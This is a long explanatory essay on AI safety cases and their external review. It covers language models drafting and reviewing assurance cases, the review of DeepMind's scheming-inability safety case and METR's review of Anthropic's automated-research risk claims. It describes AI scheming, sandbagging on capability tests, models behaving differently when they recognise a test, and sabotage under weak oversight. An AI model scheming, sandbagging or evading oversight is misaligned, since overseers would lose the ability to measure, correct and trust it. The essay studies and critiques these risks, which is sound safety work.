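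Bloomfield also measured how often a model changed the meaning of a claim. He had Google's Gemini Pro reduce 285 claims from real safety cases to a subject, a verb and an object, so that a computer could reason with them, and then turn the results back into English. Of these claims, 101 came back essentially unchanged and 148 had minor differences. The other 36, about 13%, had changed in meaning or lost some of their content. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". At that rate, a safety case with 400 claims would contain about 50 damaged ones. Some of the damage is due to the format, because three slots leave little room for conditions and exceptions. A model that drafts ordinary prose might do better.

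### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers could also use help. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to research cited in *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites Tim Kelly's 2007 warning that reviewers who have to extract an argument from so much material may end up commenting mostly on its presentation. A model that dealt with the presentation could leave them more time for the argument.

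To see how well models review, Yu and colleagues collected published assurance cases that people had written in GSN. The four they tested included cases for a pump with which patients give themselves painkillers, for part of Baidu's self-driving software and for an instant-messaging server. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed each case on four criteria, which come from the GSN standard and get progressively harder:

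- whether a reader can follow which evidence supports which claim
- whether the case obeys the rules of the notation
- whether it is complete and unambiguous
- whether the argument is convincing, or a critic can defeat it

The researchers tried three kinds of prompt, with and without step-by-step instructions and a worked example, and ran everything five times. This produced 960 reviews. One researcher rated every review for detail, factual coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

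The models were most useful on notation. With step-by-step instructions but no example, DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, had average usefulness scores (lower is better) of 1.55 on notation, 2.7 on defeating the argument and 3.15 on each of the other two criteria. In one review GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in the pump's safety case. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the lack of support for the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with overdoses, a branch that the case's writers had left unfinished.

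But all four models missed some unfinished claims and duplicate labels, even though a few lines of code would find every duplicate. Two claims in the pump's case shared the label G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did.

The reviews could sound more substantial than they were. DeepSeek-R1 produced the objection that Baidu's operating logs might not cover enough situations to support two of the claims. This was sensible, but a reviewer could raise it about almost any log. The documents behind the four cases were not public, so Yu and colleagues could give the models only descriptions of the evidence, and the models sometimes produced criticisms of valid documents as a result. When DeepSeek-R1 had a worked example to follow, its attempts to defeat the arguments scored a nearly perfect 1.1 for detail but only 3.0 for usefulness (lower is better). A manager who received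 such a review might well mistake the detail for rigour.

The models also graded the assurance cases themselves. Their average grades were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they seldom agreed about individual cases. In nine of twelve comparisons, agreement between the models was slightly worse than chance. A board should therefore give little weight to a grade from any of them.

This small study had no answer key, so it cannot show what share of the real flaws the models found. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, particularly on notation. But even a much better model cannot check a test report it has not been given. Other software has had a similar bias towards form. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that existing tools typically check structure, such as whether every claim leads to some evidence,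 and offer limited help with the content. It describes using language models to find defeaters as promising, but limited in coverage and still dependent on human judgement.

### When the same model writes and reviews

A company could use one model to draft a template, fill it in and review the result. Suppose the model misses one hazard in ten. If a reviewer also misses one in ten, independently of the model, only one hazard in a hundred escapes both. If the model reviews its own work and misses the same hazards again, one in ten still escapes. The company then has three documents that agree, but the second and third may only repeat the first, as with the 787's batteries.

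Bloomfield's translation experiment shows how this can happen on a small scale. One of his claims, "Threat assessment by system architecture", has no verb. A model might wrongly supply "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed". When the same model turns the result back into English, it will say "is adequate" again, and the two versions will match. The mistake would turn a record that somebody carried out an assessment into a claim that it was good enough.

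A second model from another company should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in an engineering report. Both listed many of the same core risks, and each added some that the other had missed. He then borrowed a method that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake:

estimated total = (number on the first list × number on the second list) ÷ number on both lists

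For an overall list of 40 defeaters, this gave an estimate of about 70. Bloomfield calls the exercise speculative and the figures not meaningful, partly because models with similar training data do not produce independent lists. In an invented example, a safety case has 40 obvious flaws and 60 subtle ones. Each model finds a random half of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones, so each lists 20, and about 10 appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, which leaves out all 60 subtle flaws. In Bloomfield's own trial, neither model found the defeater he considered most important, although they found the general class it belonged to.

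The disagreements that Yu and colleagues found do not establish that models are more independent than this, because models can give a safety case different grades and still all miss the same hazard. The study also did not test how strictly a model reviews its own work, because people had written all the cases.

Bloomfield is testing another division of labour, in which people write general "theories" of what makes a kind of system safe and a tool uses formal logic to assemble the safety case from them. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the theories are sound and apply to the system, and he calls the rest "knitting". They would not have to reread the same standard argument in every case. But he lists obstacles, including that the theories are hard to understand and that the method relies on turning claims into formal logic, the step where Gemini Pro damaged 13% of them.

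He also found that asking models for defeaters can be "somewhat addictive" and can displace thinking. For the infusion pump, a nurse and an engineer could guard against this by spending an afternoon writing down what might go wrong before either of them opens the model's draft.

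## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its external review

Six reviewers took a similar precaution with a safety case from Google DeepMind, each reading it alone and writing down doubts before the group discussed any. The safety case is about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues published it in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, and argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

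Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report that each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from public documents. Some had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield had helped invent the method they used, so he was partly judging his own work when the team concluded that the method had served them well.

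### What a scheming model would need

DeepMind's argument has two branches. One sets out what a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from its developer's, would need in order to cause severe harm:

- stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans
- at least basic situational awareness, which involves knowing facts about itself and the setting it runs in, using those facts and looking for new ones

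The other branch says that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either the stealth or the awareness, because it did badly on tests of both. In outline:

Severe harm requires stealth and awareness.
The model lacks stealth or lacks awareness.
Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

This logic is valid. If a burglar needs both the key and the alarm code, a burglar who is missing either one will fail. The reviewers object to the "or", partly because a model with only one of the two abilities might still do harm, but that is an objection to the claim that both abilities are necessary.

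Because the argument relies on two inabilities, it can still hold if the model turns out to have one of the abilities, much as a claim with two independent arguments can still hold if one fails. But a sandbagging model could deliberately fail both sets of tests, so the second set gives no protection against sandbagging.

DeepMind set a low threshold for awareness, which is cautious because it is harder to show that a model falls below a low threshold than a high one. The high threshold for stealth is less cautious, because a model could fall well short of the best humans and still be stealthy enough to carry out sabotage. DeepMind justified it by comparing models with employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company, and models get similar oversight, then only a model as stealthy as those humans could succeed. The argument therefore also depends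 on how well people watch the model, though DeepMind presents it as an argument about what the model cannot do.

### The review in five steps

The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, the stricter approach to safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020. They also took Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

1. **Check the scope.** They asked which decision the safety case was meant to support, what counted as severe harm, what the system included, where it would run and how long the conclusion would hold.
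2. **Test each inference.** Two people took one branch each, examined the logic of every step, and then criticised each other's work.
3. **List the defeaters.** They attached each doubt to the claim it threatened and, where they could see one, suggested a remedy.
4. **Weigh the evidence.** For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.
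5. **Build counter-cases.** They developed three arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion.

The six reviewers had already raised many of the doubts by the time they pooled their notes from the first reading. Those with the most experience of AI and safety assurance noticed the most. The team thinks if it had been in close contact with DeepMind, it could have sent the safety case back early and asked for what was missing.

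### What lay behind the labels

The top claim in DeepMind's CAE diagram is that model X in deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text of the paper argues for something narrower. It repeatedly refers to severe harm via scheming, its evidence concerns particular models in a loosely described internal deployment, and its abstract says "almost certainly incapable" rather than "could not". Someone who read only the top claim might think it also covered a model that openly pursues the wrong goal, or people who misuse a model. The letters X and Y add to this impression by making the argument seem to hold for any model and setting.

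DeepMind apparently chose the broad wording on purpose. The reviewers took DeepMind to be assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That explains the wording, but it makes the argument rely more on oversight. The paper does not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or how they would shut the model down. It also does not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

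The diagram cites "expert consensus" as evidence that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, and the paper references two works for this. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra describes how a model might come to deceive the people who train it. It supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but does not specify how much or how to measure it. The second work, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, treats awareness as an important part of deception, but also discusses ways a model can go wrong without any awareness. DeepMind's paper leaves out that discussion.

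In a citation audit, both links would count as weaker than claimed, because neither work specifies the threshold. In the paper's text, DeepMind acknowledges that researchers disagree about the level and kind of awareness required, and cites three further works to show this, but a reader of the diagram would see only the word "consensus". Even if Cotra and Ngo had named the same threshold, two works would be weak evidence of what experts in general believe, which DeepMind could have investigated with a survey.

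In the argument graph, the claim that humans subject to default oversight cannot cause severe harm rests on an evidence box labelled "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers could find neither. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. The paper informally outlines three threats elsewhere, including sabotage of code and of research, but this does not show that overseen humans cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind may have better evidence that it did not publish. An evidence box should lead to something a reviewer can read, but this one named only a type of evidence, which made the claim look supported.

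The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the claim. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Neither case required stealth, because people with privileged access made the change and the ordinary controls failed. Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike loss is well above it and is enough to refute the claim as worded. DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, which colleagues might notice more readily than an honest mistake, but it would then need evidence about sabotage.

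In the branch about Gemini's abilities, one box contains the claim that the model fails the "proxy tasks", tests that stand in for real situations. Eleven of them measured situational awareness. In nine of these, the model had to realise that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. Another involved repairing a broken tool and the last finding information in logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

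That makes failure much weaker evidence that the model lacks the awareness. A model that has the awareness but misses any given kind of opportunity half the time would fail all of eleven unrelated tests only once in 2,048 attempts, but all of three once in eight. The nine variants do make it less likely that a quirk of one task caused the failure, but they are little evidence of how the model would behave where there is no configuration file to change. The diagram does not show whether the tests beneath that box are of eleven kinds or three.

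### Doubts that did not change the conclusion

At least ten of the defeaters the reviewers listed were doubts that DeepMind's researchers had already published. The researchers had warned, for example, that models may act too fast for people to oversee, and that the company may have economic reasons to oversee them less closely than it oversees employees. They had also warned that the tests may be too hard or too specific, and that models may recognise that they are being tested. They wrote that their human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt". By contrast, BAE Systems kept quiet about the Nimrod's open hazards.

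After listing these doubts, DeepMind still stated that the safety case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate how much each doubt mattered or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case with unanswered defeaters is unfinished. Listing doubts can also become ceremonial if the conclusion would have been the same however serious they were.

The safety case may also hold only for a short time. DeepMind is trying to make its models better at planning, understanding people and recognising their situation because these abilities make a model more useful, but they would also undermine the safety case. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say in advance what evidence would make it stop relying on the argument.

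To weigh the evidence, the reviewers used five categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They judged the claims about Gemini 2.5 Pro as follows:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

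The test results are therefore some evidence of how Gemini behaves on DeepMind's tasks, but much weaker evidence of what it could do in daily use, with tools, memory and information that builds up over many sessions.

The reviewers did not assign numerical probabilities, because these would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. This is a little surprising, since only a year earlier Stephen Barrett, who led the review, had recommended calculating confidence in AI safety cases. The two people who weighed the evidence thought the exercise was valuable, but said its outputs "were not directly useful". The team recommends the exercise to other reviewers only if they have time.

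The three counter-cases challenge the most important parts of the argument. One is that DeepMind's tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability, partly because DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging. Another is that nobody has shown that oversight designed for employees would work on AI, which can produce more than people can check and can run as many copies that all fail in the same way. The last is that tests of a finished model are not enough without evidence about the company, such as how it controls changes to the model and who has the authority to stop a release.

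In the counter-cases, the reviewers argue only that DeepMind has not shown that Gemini cannot cause severe harm, not that it will. Some of their arguments would work against almost any AI safety case. For example, they say that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is about one in a billion. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Nimrod's flying record, that would take about three billion trials without a failure. No AI developer will manage that, so the objection shows that testing alone is not enough, but not whether DeepMind's tests were any good. The finding about the nine similar tests is more useful, because DeepMind can respond by writing different ones.

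### Did the safety case decide anything?

The reviewers judged the safety case as a document supporting a decision to deploy, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. In the model card, its public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind cites the safety case and reports that an experimental version of the model had not reached the level of ability that would trigger an alert. The safety case might still have been exploratory research. If so, its gaps matter less, because researchers can leave "severe harm" undefined until a board has to decide on a release.

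DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), cites the company's tests for deceptive alignment as evidence that the risk of severe harm is low, because the models have limited situational awareness. Outside testers thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. DeepMind was clearly willing to use such results to reassure readers, but it is less clear that a bad result would have stopped the release.

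Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks gives some reason for doubt. In February 2025 the company planned to look for the point at which a model could reason well enough to undermine human control, and a later point at which automated monitoring would no longer be an adequate defence. But the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and attaches no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Two months later, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called the approach exploratory.

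DeepMind had an alert threshold but, by its own account, no explicit rule for when the risk from misalignment would be unacceptable. A review without such a rule can easily end in approval whatever the tests show. The missing rule is only grounds for suspicion, because DeepMind's managers may have applied unpublished standards, and the September policy came out after the safety case.

The reviewers call DeepMind's safety case "unusually explicit" about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own weaknesses, and they commend DeepMind for releasing the tests so that others can use them. They regard the gaps as typical of the field and worry that criticism like theirs could discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. Nobody can check the labels in an unpublished safety case, so it would be unfair to think worse of DeepMind than of a competitor that published nothing.

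### What has happened since

DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply to the review or a revised safety case. Shortly before the review appeared, it changed its policy, updating the announcement of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) on 17 April 2026 to introduce "tracked capability levels". The new version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* includes one for stealth and situational awareness. An online commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says that the definition of this level could be more precise and that the framework does not specify when or how outside experts would take part.

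The reviewers had also noted that the safety case addressed whether a model can scheme, not whether it tends to. DeepMind researchers study that tendency in *AutoHoney*, an undated paper that describes language models as approaching the point where they may be capable of scheming. The researchers planted opportunities for scheming in four real codebases. They also introduced goals that conflicted with the developers' wishes, including one about promoting mechanical pencils, so the results do not show that models scheme without such prompting. Models that recognised the test usually schemed less. This supports the reviewers' concern about sandbagging, since a model that notices a test may behave differently.

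In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) tried to use DeepMind's safety case as a customer might. They imagined a robotics company that wanted a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. Because they could not resolve serious doubts about DeepMind's argument, they restricted the agent to product development and designed extra controls. In the end, they replaced the decision to deploy it with a decision to pay for more controls and evidence.

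The same paper warns of "pathological coherence", in which a safety case is coherent because its authors have ignored whatever does not fit. One sign is that the authors admit doubts in one place but do not let them affect the case as a whole, which fairly describes how DeepMind treated its defeaters. Another is that the argument becomes coherent only when the authors narrow the boundary of the system. Reviewers who recommend a narrower claim, as the 2026 review did to DeepMind, should keep this second sign in mind. A claim about scheming alone would match DeepMind's argument better, but other kinds of harm would then need their own safety cases.

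Barrett and Bloomfield's team also wants evidence that the person who approves a system understands its safety case. The approver would write a "Personal Understanding Statement" saying what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. They would also have to explain the argument in their own words and predict how it would change if a piece of evidence were weaker. The team has designed tests of these abilities but has not yet tried them. The statement alone could become another form to fill in. But the team also suggests that the approver defend the safety case without automated assistance, which would be hard for someone who did not understand it.

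### Few formal checks

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who criticised the template for cyberattack risks, also found that little of the work on AI safety cases had been formally peer reviewed. They list 13 documents that had not been, including several by AISI researchers and Apollo Research's proposal for safety cases about scheming, and attribute the lack of review to the speed of the field. DeepMind's scheming safety case is not on their list, and two of the 13 are company policies that nobody would expect a journal to review. But the *International AI Safety Report* relies on two of the other documents to define what a safety case is, so a mistake in one of them could spread widely.

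This work is starting to appear in formal venues. The paper by Feakins and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, and the machine learning conference ICML lists *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* for the same year. Peer review would probably help, but most of the papers that repeated the amyloid theory of muscle disease had presumably been through it. Few journal referees can spend four person-months on one paper or open every source cited for a phrase such as "expert consensus".

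Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety" if developers write them only to justify a finished model. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that AI companies should publish risk reports instead, because safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning effects on what people believe. He wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a good safety case already requires this.

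## Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and METR's review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was "very low". The report was the first of a planned series, and Opus 4.6 was then the company's most capable model. Unlike DeepMind, which cited an "expert consensus" that nobody had measured, Anthropic did ask people, but it based its conclusion mainly on the answers of 16 of its own staff.

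The worry is that AI could take over most of the work of advancing a field such as robotics, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Very fast progress could upset the balance of power between or within countries, and a model with dangerous goals could use the new technology against people. Anthropic thinks the stakes may be higher here than for any other risk it assesses. Yet this section of the report is five pages long, compared with 45 for sabotage, and ends with the most reassuring of the report's four ratings.

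Anthropic argues briefly that Opus 4.6 is not at the point of fully automating research, or very close to it. It says AI research is the field it understands best, and so serves as an early warning for the others. Anthropic therefore considers the risk "low", though by the end of the section it calls the risk "very low".

### When the tests stopped helping

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, describes the company's evidence in more detail. Anthropic was trying to rule out that the model had reached the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

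Anthropic had built tests for this. On one set of small research projects, a score below 0.6 would have shown that a model could not do the job, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Another test was to speed up low-level code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with experimental scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, but at best 190-fold with the standard scaffolding. The model fell short on a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

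The tests could give reassurance only if the model failed them. A model that cannot do small, well-defined projects cannot replace a researcher, but a model that passes may still be unable to handle a vague assignment lasting several weeks. Anthropic called most of the tests "saturated", meaning the model scored too high for them to rule anything out, and relied primarily on a staff survey instead. It admitted that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards, but that its system for making such decisions had broken down.

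### From the questionnaire to "very low"

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

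Eleven people chose it. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five. It had reason to, since several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, for example that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. In the system card, Anthropic reports that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But Anthropic later told METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that one of the five never directly answered the question.

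The survey result then passed through several summaries:

| Where | What Anthropic wrote | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The lowest answer is "unlikely", meaning under 50%, with modest improvements | |
| System card, section on the survey | 11 said unlikely, 3 likely and 2 already possible; the five then clarified their views | The word "modest", and the missing answer |
| System card, summary of results | 0 of 16 believed it possible | The five first answers, and the follow-up |
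| Risk report, table of evidence | No participant believed that the model met the threshold | The five first answers, and the follow-up |
| Risk report, conclusion | The risk is "very low" | The 50% in the question |

By the standard of a citation audit, most of these links are weaker than claimed. None contradicts the claim, because the respondents did lean towards "unlikely" in the end. Readers could have caught the problem from the system card, which gives the full breakdown a page after the "0 of 16", but not from the risk report alone. In its chapter on the release decision, Anthropic writes that none of the 16 thought near-future scaffolding would be enough, and a few sentences later that some thought sufficiently powerful scaffolding would be enough.

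The risk report also leaves out evidence in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6 for programming, and found many real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Such failures are better evidence of whether the model can do the job than a tick beside "unlikely". Anthropic mentions this finding briefly in the system card but not in the risk report's table of evidence.

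The difference between none of 16 and five of 16 is large. If the 16 had been a random sample, zero would be consistent with up to about a fifth of all technical staff believing that the model could replace a researcher, and five with anything from about 11% to 59%. But the sample was not random. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure, because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. That was sensible, although Anthropic acknowledges that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. Some respondents had used earlier versions of Opus 4.6 rather than the final one.

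The follow-up could only move the result in one direction. Suppose eight of 16 people think a replacement likely and eight think it unlikely, but two in each group tick the wrong box by mistake. The first count is still eight to eight. If the company then contacts only those who ticked "likely", it will find two mistakes and report six to ten, but miss the two mistakes among the "unlikely" answers. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting everyone, or by looking for inconsistent answers in both groups.

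Anthropic had not decided in advance what result would rule out the threshold. It expected only that a model able to replace researchers would get many positive answers across most areas of its work. Five positive answers out of 16 might well have been few enough to rule out the threshold by that loose standard, so Anthropic could have published the first answers in its risk report and still defended its conclusion.

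The largest gap in the argument is in its last step, from "under 50%" to "very low". Anthropic could have closed some of this gap, because automating all research is harder than replacing an entry-level researcher, and even a model that automated all research might not cause a catastrophe. But the report attributes the very low risk to the model's limited abilities and doesn't quantify either of these points.

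### What METR objected to

METR's reviewers saw the questionnaire, which Anthropic has not published. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), they assess the main claims on three dimensions:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim.
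- **Agreement:** whether METR believes the claim, on this evidence or any other.

For the first two, the possible grades are "sufficient", "significant issues" and "critical issues". METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but was uncertain whether this inability was enough to make the risk low. It found significant issues in Anthropic's reasoning for all three claims.

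METR gave no "critical" grades, but this offers limited reassurance about the report's arguments, because METR reserves that grade for flaws serious enough to make it disagree with the report's main conclusion. If METR already believes the conclusion for other reasons, it would grade even a very bad argument as only "significant". METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers had been inadequate. A separate grade for how well the report's own evidence supports its conclusion would be easier to interpret.

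METR's more serious objections concern what the survey could measure. METR thinks the lowest answer was too broad. It also doubts that people can judge how AI affects their work, and has some evidence from a randomised trial it published in 2025. Experienced programmers in the trial believed that AI tools had cut their working time by 20%, when the tools had lengthened it by 19%. The same overestimate in Anthropic's survey would have made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was. The trial is therefore a good reason to distrust the survey, but not to think that its results were too reassuring.

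The questionnaire's wording is a better reason for that suspicion. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safeguards that crossing the threshold would trigger, and began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this might nudge people towards low estimates, but treated it as a minor issue, along with the small sample and the selective follow-up. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with them.

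Two of METR's objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thinks AI research probably is one, but wanted a comparison of how well AI does in each field. Second, Anthropic considered only full automation. Progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction. A model could therefore be dangerous even if all 16 employees were right that it could not replace a researcher.

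METR suggests adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also wants a larger sample, neutral wording, a description of how long each person had used the model, and measures that might give earlier warning, such as how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Most of this would take Anthropic very little effort. A 1% option would help only if people can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, and METR's doubts about respondents' judgement suggest that many cannot.

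### Right, but on other evidence

METR found the evidence in the risk report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed partly because it had tested the model itself, and partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also sent METR unpublished analyses of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, which METR found useful but not enough on their own.

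Being right about one model is little evidence that a company's method works, even though the company could reasonably reply that the remaining criticism is a dispute about paperwork. A review that passes every system is also right about the safe ones. Anthropic's survey was better than such a review, because a model that could obviously replace researchers would presumably have drawn many more positive answers. But the survey was much less able to catch a model that most staff thought had a 40% chance of replacing researchers, since they would all have ticked "unlikely".

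The outside evidence also came too late to help with the release. In the spring, METR could look back on months of public use, but Anthropic had no such record when it decided to release Opus 4.6. If the staff had been wrong, the first evidence might have been the harm itself. People at the Ministry of Defence similarly trusted the Nimrod because of its flying record, which covered 30 years rather than months.

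Anthropic did take precautions in case it was wrong. If it had found that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, its policy would have required a certain level of security and a written argument that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The model already had that security, and Anthropic wrote the argument anyway because it was unsure. This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful result, but it also meant that the staff's survey answers had little effect on the model's safeguards.

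### The terms of the review

METR began its review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small group of METR staff a supplementary document. It contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review.

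In the original version of its review, METR (2026) assessed the risk report as it then stood and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR graded this as a significant issue with the information provided. It proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence and add the word "modest", and raised the grade for information to "sufficient". METR was therefore grading a risk report that did not yet exist. Someone who reads only the updated version's summary will see that METR had no issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and will find in a footnote that this depends on the changes. METR sensibly recommends the original version.

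Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could ask METR to remove sensitive information before publication. METR was free to disclose any redactions, and it reports that there were none. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. It did not do so, though the review was unflattering, and that counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have asked questions if none had appeared. The announcement gives less protection against a reviewer who softens a criticism to avoid a veto, although nothing suggests that METR did so. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer's rights to redactions.

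METR has already worked on different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

### Two more favourable reviews

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work twice before, both times on sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation to raise the chance of a later catastrophe. In October 2025 it examined a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence rigorous enough to support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's main reservation was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals without putting the reasoning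 into words, and that Anthropic's evaluations could therefore miss it.

That review began while Anthropic was still writing. METR saw drafts, interviewed key employees and asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, largely because Anthropic had dealt with the others. Anthropic released its report together with METR's review and an internal one, as it announced in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By contrast, METR delivered its review of the automated research section about two months after the date of the February 2026 risk report. People could therefore read that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold well before METR delivered its review.

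In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026, summary). The full *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) also criticizes Anthropic for using a small staff survey as its main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities. METR did not expect the survey to catch worrying new abilities reliably.

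METR thus relied more on outside evidence with each review, though this does not show that Anthropic was becoming careless. In its sabotage reports, the company could also argue from the model's behaviour and from its own monitoring, so a weak survey weakened its case less. For automated research, its only argument was that the model lacked the necessary capabilities, which became harder to show as the models improved.

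### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic answered METR's questions in private. It said, for instance, that the employee who never gave a direct answer "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it justifies leaving the answer out of the count rather than recording it as a no.

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" rather than "very low", according to a news item on the trading platform Webull (2026). Anthropic reported that AI had made its own research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This comes closer to addressing METR's objection about acceleration, because a company can estimate a change in speed long before a model replaces anyone. The estimate is only as good as Anthropic's measurements, and people's impressions of their own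 speed have already proved unreliable.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident than in earlier reports about Model 2, an unreleased system, because the company's most concrete tests no longer register improvements. But most of its tests for automated research could no longer rule anything out as early as February, when Anthropic still rated the risk "very low".

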